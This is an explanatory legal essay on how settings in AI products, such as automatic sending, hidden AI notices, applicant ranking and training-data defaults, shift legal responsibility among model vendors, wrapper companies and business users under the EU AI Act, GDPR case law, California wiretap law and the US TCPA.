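# How configuration settings shift responsibility between AI vendors, wrapper companies and business users

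## The deployment chain and its settings

Most AI products reach the public through more than one company. A model vendor trains and supplies an AI model, the software that turns a request into text, a prediction or an action. A wrapper company builds a product on that model and sells it. A business user buys the product and uses it on customers, job applicants or the public. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions two such products: exam-supervision software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition for universities, and copywriting software that repackages GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

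Each of these companies can change what the product does through a setting, called a configuration switch, without rewriting code or retraining the model. A switch might determine whether messages wait for a person's approval, or whether people are told they are dealing with AI. The default is the switch's position if nobody changes it. Changing a switch can change which company has to answer to a regulator, a court or an injured person. Often only part of the responsibility shifts, because the company that built the switch has usually also done something legally relevant.

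### One assistant and six switches

In an invented example, a wrapper company sells an office assistant that runs on a vendor's model. One customer, a firm of 40 people that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants, uses the assistant for sales email and hiring. Nobody at the firm has trained a model or seen the assistant's code. The firm influences the assistant only through what its staff type and a settings page with six switches.

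| Switch | Who made the option available | Default | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send emails without approval | Wrapper company | Off; drafts wait for a person | The firm's sales manager |
| Hide the AI notice | Wrapper company | Notice visible | The firm's sales manager |
| Rank applicants | Wrapper company, as a tool that scores any set of documents | Off | The firm's office manager, who pointed it at CVs |
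| Turn off the content filter | Model vendor; the wrapper company passed the option on | Filter on | The firm's office manager |
| Share data for training | Wrapper company | On | Nobody |
| Act without approval, for example delete files | Wrapper company | Off; the assistant asks each time | A sales clerk, who clicked "always allow" |

Staff at the firm changed the settings for ordinary reasons. Approving every email was slow, the notice seemed to put buyers off, and the filter kept blocking descriptions of boning knives. Nobody looked at the training setting, so the firm's correspondence has gone into the wrapper company's training data since the firm signed up.

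### Three decisions behind a switch

For each setting, someone made the option available, someone chose its default, and someone changed the default or left it alone. When an automatic email causes trouble, the sales manager's click is the easiest of these decisions to find because it is recent and probably logged. But the wrapper company had already decided that one click would release any number of emails, with no daily cap and no sample for a person to read. With a cap, the same click would have done less harm. Defaults matter most to customers who never open the settings page. The firm made no identifiable decision about training data, so the wrapper company in effect made it for them.

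A choice at one layer also limits the choices at the next. If the vendor doesn't let anyone turn off the content filter, the firm has to keep it on. If the wrapper company removes the approval step, the firm must either accept automatic sending or stop using the feature. The firm can't see some of these limits. *Position is Power* (2025) deals with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of whatever a user types. Every organisation in the chain can add its own, and each can see only its own. So when the firm tells the assistant to sound confident about delivery dates, the result also depends on instructions that nobody at the firm can read. Providers also regularly update their models, which can change the effect of a setting that the firm has left alone, and Cobbe and colleagues note that customers may lack the means to check the models again each time.

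Customers have less influence over providers than providers have over them. According to Cobbe and colleagues, this is because a large provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may be unable to run its product without the provider. The provider can therefore offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses that the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, depend on the tools and permissions that people give them. A vendor cannot fully foresee these risks before someone further down the chain has assembled and deployed the agent. On that view, the office assistant's permission to delete files without asking accounts for much of its risk, and the vendor did not grant that permission.

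### Duty, liability, contract and blame

Suppose the assistant sends messages without approval and tells a restaurant owner that a fryer has a safety certificate it doesn't have. The owner buys the fryer, and an inspector closes the kitchen for a week. Most people would call the firm responsible, but they could mean several things by that.

Calling a firm responsible could mean that it broke a legal duty, something the law requires of it in advance. One example is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which a regulator can enforce even if nobody is harmed. Liability for damage is the obligation to compensate someone who was harmed, and a breach of duty does not always create it. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives individuals no right to sue under it, so an injured person needs a claim under another law. The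 EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers one for some kinds of damage. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) sums up the directive's effect as treating AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers.

How well such claims will work is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two reasons. Injured people will find it hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially when companies do not publish how they manage risk. Model developers, application builders, deployers and users also all contribute to the outcome.

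Contractual responsibility is what the companies in the chain have promised one another. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) covers the terms of service of AI coding agents, under which users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did by itself. Such terms do not distinguish between delegating a task and using a tool. The paper suggests recording separately who initiated an action, who approved the plan and who carried it out, which would at least show whose approval was missing when the false email went out. Terms like these can settle how the firm and the wrapper company divide the cost, but they do not bind the restaurant owner, who never agreed to them.

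Moral blame depends on what people knew and could have done. A sales manager who had seen the assistant invent certificates in earlier drafts deserves more blame than one whom the wrapper company had assured that the assistant checks its facts, although the restaurant loses a week's takings in either case. *The Conscience Fallacy* draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued in a debate over guns that action belongs to the person and the tool together. It concludes that responsibility extends to everyone whose judgment the model carries. This is a good reason to look beyond the last person to click, but it doesn't measure anyone's share of responsibility. Sometimes every share may look too small for serious blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

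### Legal roles and the three layers

European law assigns most of its duties by role, and the roles do not match the three layers one to one. The two that matter most under the AI Act are provider and deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the vendor is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. The wrapper company is a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a provider of an AI system that integrates a model. The firm is a deployer.

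The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses a different pair of roles from the AI Act. A controller determines why and how to process personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and instructions. When the assistant writes to a buyer or reads a CV, the firm is normally the controller and the wrapper company is often only its processor. In that case, the wrapper company has heavier duties than the firm for the product under the AI Act, but lighter duties for the data under the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation and the GDPR as enshrining a fundamental right. This difference helps explain why the main duties fall on the maker of the product under the AI Act and on whoever decides what happens to people's data under the GDPR.

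The GDPR also assigns roles separately for each use of data, so changing a single setting can change a company's role. If the wrapper company trains on the firm's emails, it is using them for its own purposes. Cobbe and colleagues think that this is likely to make a provider a controller for that use, even though providers typically call themselves processors in their service agreements. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently decided these roles by the facts rather than the contract. But someone still has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate, and a firm of 40 people is unlikely to do so over a training default it never noticed.

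The AI Act's roles are less clear than their definitions suggest. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a company must have over a contractor's work to count as having "had a system developed". The answer would decide whether the kitchen-equipment firm was a provider if it paid a freelancer to assemble an assistant under the firm's own name. Under the European Commission's transparency guidelines, one organisation can hold several roles at once. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a company that builds a generative system in-house and then makes deepfakes with it. According to the Commission's *Article 25* page, a customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, such as one for recruitment, becomes its provider.

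Actual chains are often longer than three links. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, counts four kinds of actor by separating companies that fine-tune a model (train it further for a narrower job) from those that integrate it into a product. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real chains as far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. Microsoft's Anahita Valakche said in IAPP's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* that her company often fine-tunes several models and combines them into different systems, which then interact with other systems. Some suppliers have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of outside companies that make the tools an agent uses, such as a calendar or payment connector, which are neither model providers nor system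 providers. The three-layer model is a simplification, but it is enough to show most of the difficulties.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them accountable. Political theorists and ethicists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, pointing out that groups and organisations write most software and often include other people's components. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her argument that many hands is one of four barriers to accountability, and finds that the failure to deal with these barriers in the 1990s and 2000s has left people just as exposed, with more at stake. Another barrier was that software vendors claimed strong property rights over their programs but disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did.

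Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since taken a different form. In Nissenbaum's time, a vendor typically assembled components into a finished product and shipped it. Now several organisations each run and control a part as an online service, and the product exists only while data flows between them. They call this arrangement an algorithmic supply chain. According to a review of the paper in the online law journal Jotwell, most proposals for regulating algorithms assume that some entity has the power to control the system. Cobbe and colleagues deny that such an entity always exists.

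Their most useful idea for the office assistant is the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Assessing the risk of the applicant ranking requires knowing both how the model was made and how the firm hires. The vendor does not know that anyone is ranking CVs with its model, while the firm does not know what the model learned about CVs in training and will inherit any bias without being told. The wrapper company has only a partial view of both.

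Cobbe and colleagues do not conclude that everyone is equally responsible, since some companies in a chain only supply supporting services with no real effect on the outcome, and those that do affect it control different parts. They want regulators to work out who did what for whom before assigning accountability, but acknowledge that they offer no concrete method for doing so. Their paper is also conceptual, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have done relatively little to document who supplies whom in practice.

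Part of their criticism of the AI Act is out of date. They wrote about the proposal, which they thought could make companies far downstream responsible for training and testing while the company that did that work had no obligations. Lawmakers later added duties for providers of general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that a gap remains, because the Act relies on downstream companies to manage risks with whatever information they receive from upstream, which may come too late or be too general.

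### Duties that fit the role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper by the software industry's trade association BSA, argues that lawmakers should give each company duties that fit its role, because each knows different things. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators, BSA's word for wrapper companies, know what they changed. Deployers know how the system is actually used, so BSA regards them as generally best placed to arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. BSA cites privacy law's split between controllers and processors as a precedent.

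This argument has a lot in its favour, because a duty that a company cannot carry out protects nobody. Cobbe and colleagues similarly warn that companies with impossible duties may simply pretend to comply. But the controller-processor split is an awkward precedent, since Cobbe and colleagues criticise it for making the customer mainly answerable when the customer often has the least control. BSA also largely takes the limits of each company's knowledge as given. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons why knowledge of risks fails to pass down a chain. Where a vendor keeps its test results secret, it could end the firm's ignorance by sharing them, so that ignorance seems a poor reason for excusing the vendor.

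The deployer is also not always best placed to catch a problem, even in its own use of the product. Staff can check a sales email before it goes out, but bias in how the product ranks applicants only shows up across many of them. A firm that hires five people a year will probably never see it, however carefully the office manager reads each result.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would instead divide responsibility by what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That would cover the wrapper company's failure to cap automatic sending. But it would be less predictable than dividing responsibility by role, which a company can usually work out before it sells anything. The four factors have no weights, so much would depend on whoever judges the case afterwards.

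People at the end of the chain depend on the remedies available when something goes wrong. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish four responses to a harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. The researchers apply these to a health-care chain under three simplified market structures and argue that a company's position and power affect which responses are likely. The example shows how redress can fail but is little evidence of how often it does.

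If the assistant wrongly ranks an applicant last, the firm can correct the mistake by switching the ranking off and reading her application again. It might also pay her compensation, though she would first have to find out that software had ranked her. Only the wrapper company or the vendor can prevent the same mistake at the wrapper company's other customers, and neither has much reason to listen to a firm of 40 people. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) expects small businesses that deal directly with the public to be in this position often. He recommends that regulators require channels through which such a business can send a problem back up the chain to the supplier best able to fix it.

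## Facebook fan pages and responsibility for personal data

Long before anyone sold office assistants built on language models, European courts dealt with small organisations that use a large company's service on terms they cannot change. In the leading case, about a German education company's Facebook page, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided that a customer can become responsible for what a provider does with personal data by choosing a few options, even if the customer never sees the data.

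### The fan page in Schleswig-Holstein

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein promoted its courses on a Facebook fan page, an account that businesses and individuals use to present themselves to the public. When someone opened the page, Facebook stored a cookie with a unique code on the visitor's device, where it stayed active for two years. Facebook could match the code with the connection data of its registered users. It used the data it collected to compile statistics about the page's visitors, which it gave to Wirtschaftsakademie in anonymous form, free of charge and on non-negotiable terms.

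In November 2011 the state's data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page, because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that it had not asked Facebook to process any data that the company controlled or could influence, and that the authority should have pursued Facebook instead. Two German courts sided with the company. The second court reasoned that Facebook alone had decided why and how to process the data, according to the judgment as reproduced in a student moot court's case bundle (CEEMC, 2019). Germany's Federal Administrative Court also doubted that the company was a controller, but asked the CJEU whether it could still be responsible for choosing an unsuitable supplier.

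The CJEU rejected the assumption behind that question. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-210/16* (2018), the company was a controller jointly responsible with Facebook. The Court accepted that Facebook was the main decision-maker and that merely using a social network does not make anyone a joint controller. But by creating the page, the company gave Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on the devices of everyone who visited it, including people without a Facebook account.

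The company also set parameters for the statistics, using filters that Facebook supplied. These filters let a page's owner define the criteria for the statistics and designate the categories of people whose data Facebook would use. The owner could ask for visitors' age, sex, occupation, lifestyle and purchasing habits, and for geographical data that would help it decide where to hold events. Because Facebook had to process personal data to produce these statistics, an owner who requested them was also requesting that processing. On that reasoning, the owner helps determine the purposes and means of the processing, as the law's definition of a controller requires.

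The company's lack of access to the raw data did not free it from responsibility. Facebook had to collect personal data to produce the anonymous statistics, and the law did not require every joint controller to have access to that data. The Court applied the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR had replaced days earlier. *Facebook fan page case*, by the barrister Sara Mansoori (2018), notes that the change makes little difference, because the GDPR defines a controller in materially the same way and neither law mentions access.

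The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal. Organisations may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so an authority has to assess each one's responsibility on the facts. The company's share seemed greater for visitors without a Facebook account, because simply opening its page started the processing of their data. The ruling also lets a regulator start with a platform's local business customer, since the German authority could act against the company without first asking the Irish authority that supervised Facebook's European subsidiary to intervene.

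It was unclear how much the ruling depended on the filters. Verfassungsblog (2018), a German constitutional law blog, published the objection that if letting Facebook place a cookie were enough, an ordinary Twitter user would also be a joint controller, since visitors to the user's timeline receive one too. The Court's emphasis on the filters suggested that it required more than that. A year later, it had to decide a case that involved no filters.

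### Four later rulings

Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, embedded Facebook's "Like" button in its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook when the page loaded, whether or not they clicked it. The retailer chose no audience and received no statistics, but the CJEU held in its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019) that it could still be a joint controller. According to *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, the Court reasoned that the retailer knew the button collected data, made the transfer possible by installing it, and gained publicity for its goods on Facebook.

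The law firm Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* explains that the ruling also limited joint control to operations whose purposes and means the parties determine together. Fashion ID was responsible for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook but, in principle, not for what Facebook did afterwards. It needed visitors' consent only for collecting and sending the data. If it relied on a legitimate interest instead, it needed one of its own, and the law firm Wiggin notes that Facebook would have needed one too.

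Lithuania's public health centre had even less to do with the data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it arranged for a company to develop a mobile app and planned to buy it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Controllership in App Development* recounts that the app went live before the centre had bought it and without an agreement between the two. The centre then ran out of funding and told the developer to stop mentioning the centre publicly, but the app stayed available. When the Lithuanian authority investigated both as joint controllers, the centre objected that it had never processed any user data.

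In *Case C‑683/21* (2023), the CJEU held that an organisation in this position can be a controller if it took part in determining the purposes and means. It need not have handled data, signed an agreement on joint control or bought the app. The centre could avoid being a controller by showing that it had expressly objected before the developer released the app to the public. The EU news service IEU Monitoring reports that an authority may fine a controller only for intentional or negligent conduct, and may fine it for what its processor did, so far as the controller is responsible for it. The Court excluded cases where the processor acted for its own purposes, or in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to.

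Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as the Court's first Grand Chamber ruling on legal responsibility for AI tools, although the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. That is a generous reading of a case about a pandemic app, but the centre's position resembles that of many AI customers, who commission software for their own purposes and leave the supplier to run it.

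The case of IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, extended the test to organisations that write the rules. The association's framework sets out how websites and advertisers should record a user's consent choices in a string of characters. The Belgian authority treated the association as a controller and fined it €250,000. According to Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024), the association argued that it did not combine the string with the IP addresses needed to identify anyone and could not see its members' data.

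The Court rejected both arguments. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) explains that the framework contained binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and passing on personal data. An association that influences processing in this way for its own purposes is a joint controller with its members. The Court again limited this responsibility, holding that the association's role in recording consent did not automatically make it answerable for the targeted advertising that followed. The case suggests that an AI wrapper company or model vendor could become a joint controller by giving its customers binding instructions on handling personal data, even if it never receives the data.

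The newest ruling concerns the company that runs the service. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her €7,000, and an appeal court reversed the award, reasoning that Russmedia merely hosted what its users posted. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU found that Russmedia was a joint controller with the unknown advertiser.

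The Court based much of its reasoning on Russmedia's terms of use, which let Russmedia use, distribute, modify and reproduce content and transfer it to partners. This suggested that Russmedia was publishing for its own commercial purposes as well as for the advertiser. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, adds that the Court relied on the marketplace's control over how advertisements spread and on its acceptance of anonymous ones. The Court seems to treat these features as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough.

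The Russmedia judgment also requires a marketplace to check, before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. EU rules that protect hosting companies from liability do not excuse the marketplace from this duty. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, infers that data protection duties may arise while a company is still designing a service. She doubts that the ruling applies to every service, because it is unclear how far the result depended on Russmedia's unusually broad rights. That question matters to any AI company whose terms reserve wide rights over what customers type.

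### Whether the test makes almost everyone a controller

Critics have objected to this line of cases from the start. Mansoori remarked that some people would find it startling to call the education company a controller when it had no access to the data and little real say over the processing. *CJEU Decides the IAB Europe Case Expanding the Concept of Controllership*, a post on the Inside Privacy blog of Covington, the law firm that acted for IAB Europe, argues that a controller's purpose can now apparently be very abstract, since an interest in promoting digital advertising was enough. Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in Fashion ID, had asked whether an electricity supplier would also be a joint controller if making the processing possible were enough.

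The electricity supplier is fairly easy to exclude. The Court requires both influence over the processing and a purpose of one's own, and the supplier has neither. The Court also said in the fan page case that ordinary use of a network is not enough. Fashion ID then limited responsibility to particular stages of the processing, and under the Lithuanian case an organisation that objects in time may avoid responsibility.

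The Court read the definition broadly to give people effective and complete protection. If only Facebook had been responsible, people without an account who looked up a course would have had no claim against the organisation that drew them to the page.

This reply works less well for a small business that clearly did have some influence. Unequal responsibility helps the business when a regulator sets a fine or when the controllers divide the cost between themselves, but much less against an injured person. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, each controller involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage owes the injured person the full amount, and must then recover the other controllers' shares from them. A firm of 40 people could have to pay in full and then pursue a much larger supplier for its share.

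A small controller may also be unable to do what the law requires. Arthur Cox gives the example of Fashion ID, which had to tell visitors about the processing but did not know what Facebook would do with their data. Limiting Fashion ID's duty to collection and transfer eases the problem, though visitors are likely to care most about what happens after the transfer. The objection is therefore weak as a general claim but much stronger for small customers, who often cannot tell in advance when they have enough influence to count as controllers.

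### Essential means and standard settings

None of these rulings concerned a supplier doing routine work for a customer. The main guidance for such cases comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 07/2020* on controllers and processors, finalised in July 2021, only a controller may decide the purpose of the processing. The Board is more flexible about the means, which it divides into two groups.

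The controller has to decide the essential means, which are closely tied to the purpose and scope of the processing. They include which personal data the parties process, whose data it is, how long they keep it and who receives it. A processor can choose non-essential, practical means, such as the particular software or the detailed security measures, without becoming a controller.

Under this division, the wrapper company in the running example can decide where to locate its servers and how to encrypt the firm's email while remaining a processor. It can't decide by itself to keep the email for ten years or to hand it to other companies. Some choices are harder to classify, such as replacing one language model with another. This looks like a choice of software, but switching to a different vendor's model also changes who receives the data.

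Most customers buy a standard product with its settings already in place. The Board accepts that this is normal and thinks the customer can still be the controller. The supplier must describe the service in detail, and the customer must make the final decision to approve how the data is processed. After that, the supplier may not change essential elements without the customer's approval. The Board also does not accept weak bargaining power as a reason for a small customer to agree to terms that break data protection law.

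So a customer that accepts a vendor's standard settings in effect adopts them as its own. This is a demanding view of a firm that clicked through a sign-up page, but it also helps the customer, because a customer can only approve a use of data that has been described. A supplier that mentions a use only in a linked policy, or introduces it in an update, will find it harder to argue that the customer approved it.

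Newer guidance applies these roles to AI without changing them. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024*, from December 2024, deals mainly with how developers may lawfully train models on personal data. It rejects the assumption that a trained model is always anonymous, and expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A business user that is a controller therefore can't leave the lawfulness of training entirely to its vendor. In October 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, revised its guidance on generative AI to help them work out whether they are controllers, joint controllers or processors. The EU bodies' joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which the IAPP described as coming soon, may go further.

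### The training switch

The kitchen-equipment firm never changed the training setting, so its correspondence has gone into the wrapper company's training data. The correspondence includes personal data, because a restaurant's emails contain the names and opinions of the people who write them, and CVs contain much more.

The wrapper company is only a processor when the assistant drafts a reply to a chef, but it serves its own purposes when it trains on the chef's message. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor as a controller for any processing where it breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means itself. The Board's guidelines give the closely similar example of a marketing company that advertises to a client's customers and then uses the client's customer database to develop its own business. The company becomes a controller for the second use.

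Even if the contract openly allows training, the wrapper company is still a controller for that training under the ordinary definition, so it needs its own legal ground for using the chef's message. It must also tell him about the use and respond to his requests to see or erase his data. Both duties are awkward to carry out because the chef has probably never heard of the wrapper company.

The firm has duties as well. Letting the wrapper company have the emails for its own use is a disclosure, and the firm is the controller for that disclosure. It needs a legal ground, and it has to consider whether the new use is compatible with the reason for which it received the emails. It must also tell correspondents and applicants who receives their data. If a CV mentions a disability or trade union membership, the firm would normally need the applicant's explicit consent, and it is hard to see a firm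 asking for that so that its software supplier can improve a product. (Whether software may sort the applicants at all is a separate matter, on which the Court's SCHUFA ruling on automated decisions bears.)

Whether the firm is also a joint controller with the wrapper company depends on what it did and gained. Like Fashion ID, it made the transfer possible, here by connecting its mailbox. But Fashion ID knew what the button did and wanted the publicity, while the firm didn't know about the training and gained at most a slightly better product some months later. If it had left the switch on in exchange for a discount, or chosen which mailboxes to include, it would look much more like the fan page owner. Even then, under Fashion ID, the firm's joint responsibility would probably cover collecting the emails and passing them on, not everything the wrapper company later did with the trained model.

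| Training switch | Wrapper company's role in training | What the firm answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Off, and the wrapper company complies | None; it remains a processor for drafting | Its own use of the data, its choice of supplier and a proper processing contract |
| On by default, and the firm never noticed | Controller | Disclosing the data without a legal ground or notice, though it can argue that it never agreed |
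| On because the firm accepted a discount | Controller, probably jointly with the firm for the transfer | The transfer, with much less room to argue |
| On, but only to adapt a private version for the firm | Processor | The training as well, since it serves the firm's own purpose |
| Off, but the wrapper company trains anyway | Controller under Article 28(10) | Little, if it chose the supplier carefully and acts once it finds out |

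The second row, which describes the firm's actual position, is the least certain. In the Lithuanian case, silence did not protect the health centre, which would have had to object before the app went live. But the Court also said that a controller should not be fined for processing it could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to. Much would depend on how plainly the wrapper company disclosed the default. The firm's ignorance would look careless if the notice was next to the switch at sign-up, but most of the blame would stay with the wrapper company if it was deep in a policy. Either way, the firm would have to act once it knew.

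Turning the switch off stops new emails from going into training but doesn't remove the old ones. Once a developer has trained a model on a message, removing the message's influence is difficult. The firm should therefore also ask which data the wrapper company has already used and whether it will delete the stored copies, and should correct its own privacy notice.

The firm's switch may also have no effect further up the chain. If the wrapper company sends each email to a model vendor, the vendor is normally a further processor, which the firm must have authorised at least in general terms. The GDPR requires the wrapper company to impose the same data protection duties on the vendor, and makes it liable to the firm if the vendor fails to meet them. But if the wrapper company's own account with the vendor has a training option that someone has left on, the vendor also becomes a controller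 for its training, and the firm has no setting to stop it.

### Ambriz v. Google

Under European law, a supplier's responsibility depends on what it has decided to do with data, while under one reading of California's wiretapping law it depends on what the supplier is able to do with the data. That law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, prohibits outsiders from secretly listening in on a telephone call. It does not treat the people on the call as eavesdroppers, so a company can use a recording device on its own calls without breaking this provision. It is unclear whether an AI service that listens for the company is more like the device or an outsider.

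In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over Google's call-centre product. The product transcribes calls as they happen, analyses them and suggests replies to the human agent. The callers said nobody had told them Google was listening. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies they had called.

Federal judges in California have disagreed about such arguments. Some treat a software supplier as an extension of its customer unless it uses the calls for its own ends, which is close to the European question. Others think the capability to do so is enough. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin took the second view and refused to dismiss the case. Another part of the statute already covers people who use what they have overheard, so requiring actual use for listening in as well would make that part largely redundant.

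The callers relied on Google's terms of service, under which Google would not train AI models on a customer's data without that customer's permission. Google saw this as a restriction, but in the judge's view it did not remove the capability that the callers had alleged. The judge decided only that the callers had alleged enough to continue, not that Google had broken the law. Other judges are free to prefer the narrower test.

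Under the GDPR, a supplier remains a processor if it could train on customers' data but doesn't, and turning the training switch off is usually enough to keep it one. Under the reading in Ambriz, the existence of the switch may count against the supplier whichever way the customer sets it, because it shows that the supplier can use the calls once someone agrees. Russmedia brings European law a little closer to this, because the Court treated broad rights in the terms of use as a sign of the company's own purposes, but Russmedia had also published the advertisement.

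The customer is exposed in California too, because the statute also covers anyone who helps an outsider listen in. If the kitchen-equipment firm connected the assistant to its telephone line and sold to restaurants there, turning off training would not be enough. The firm would also need to tell callers about the assistant at the start of the call and get their consent, since the statute is aimed at listening without consent. The law allows $5,000 for each violation even if the caller has lost nothing, so a few hundred calls could cost the firm more than the assistant had saved it.

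## Automatic sending and who counts as the sender

When the sales manager let the assistant send email without approval, the kitchen-equipment firm began contacting restaurant owners whom no one on its staff had chosen. Laws on unwanted messages place most of their duties on whoever "makes" a call or "initiates" an email, words that suggest a person deciding to contact someone. Years before anyone sold AI assistants, American regulators had to apply those words to software in a dispute over three phone apps.

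### YouMail, Glide and TextMe

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires consent for some automated calls, including calls to mobile phones from an automatic dialling system, or "autodialer". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, counts text messages as calls. A recipient can sue for $500 per violation, or three times that if the caller knowingly broke the law. Companies whose apps sent texts for their users therefore wanted to know who legally counted as the caller.

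The statute doesn't define "make", so the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015) set out a two-part test. A party makes a call if it takes the steps necessary to physically place the call, or if it is so involved in placing the call that the law should treat it as having initiated it. A company with only a minor role in the chain of events meets neither condition.

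YouMail's app answered missed calls and could text a reply to callers who left a voicemail. The user chose whether to send replies, which groups of callers should get them, how the user's name appeared and whether to add a message. YouMail included a link to its website in each text, where recipients could opt out. The FCC considered the link too small a share of the content to matter, and decided that the user made the texts. It also noted that YouMail had not preset any options that caused replies to go out.

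Glide's video messaging service worked only between people who had the app. One commenter told the FCC that until late July 2013 Glide texted a download link to everyone in a new user's address book unless the user opted out. Glide answered that its users now decided whether, when and to whom to send invitations and could edit the suggested wording. The FCC found that Glide itself made the automatic texts, because the user had no discernible part in sending them, choosing who got them or writing them.

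TextMe, a free calling and texting app, also grew through invitations. To send them, users had to tap a button marked "invite your friends", choose all or some of their contacts, and tap again. TextMe wrote the invitation, which concerned the FCC because the text advertised TextMe. But the FCC considered the user to be the maker of the messages, because the user had made enough choices to "effectively program" the system that sent them.

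The FCC considered the decision to send, the recipients, the timing and the wording, and wording seems to have counted least. TextMe controlled all of the wording, yet the FCC did not treat it as the maker of the texts. Glide was treated as the maker mainly because its app sent invitations by default unless the user stopped it, whereas TextMe's app sent none until the user chose to. The recipients might have been the same people, and just as annoyed, because a TextMe user could invite a whole address book with one choice.

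This helps the wrapper company in the running example, which shipped the assistant with automatic sending off. If it had shipped with sending on and left customers to find the setting that turns it off, it would look more like Glide. The FCC also listed conduct that could make a platform responsible even when its customers trigger the messages, such as knowingly letting clients use it for unlawful purposes or helping them falsify the number a recipient sees.

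Splitting the work between companies didn't help either. In the same order, the FCC considered a beauty salon that had hired Textmunications to text its customers. Textmunications stored the numbers and paid another company, Air2Web, to send the messages. Both argued that neither company's equipment could do everything an autodialer does. The FCC replied that the combined equipment could be an autodialer, whoever owned the parts. The same reasoning could apply to an AI product that one company sells, using a second company's model and a third company's telephone service.

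### The FCC ruling after McLaughlin

Until 2025 many federal trial judges had to follow an FCC order like this one, because seven federal appeals courts had held that the FCC's reading of the Act bound trial courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?*, 2025). On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that position by six votes to three in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson. Trial courts must now interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect" (National Law Review, *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that campaigns for business interests, points out that this applies to civil enforcement actions as well as private suits.

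So a judge may now decide that TextMe was the maker after all. The FCC's test will probably keep much of its influence, because its first part is close to the ordinary meaning of making a call, and a judge starting afresh would have to adopt something similar. The second part is more open to challenge because it depends on the "goals and purposes" of the Act, which give a court little guidance when a platform's involvement is considerable but indirect.

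Courts had already weakened other parts of the 2015 order. A federal appeals court set aside its broad definition of an autodialer in 2018, and in Facebook v. Duguid (2021) the Supreme Court adopted a narrow one, which generally excludes software that texts people from a stored list. Since McLaughlin, some trial judges have also rejected the FCC's view that a text is a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions, while others still follow it. If the assistant texted the firm's existing customers, the firm might well count as the maker of the texts without having broken the autodialer rule.

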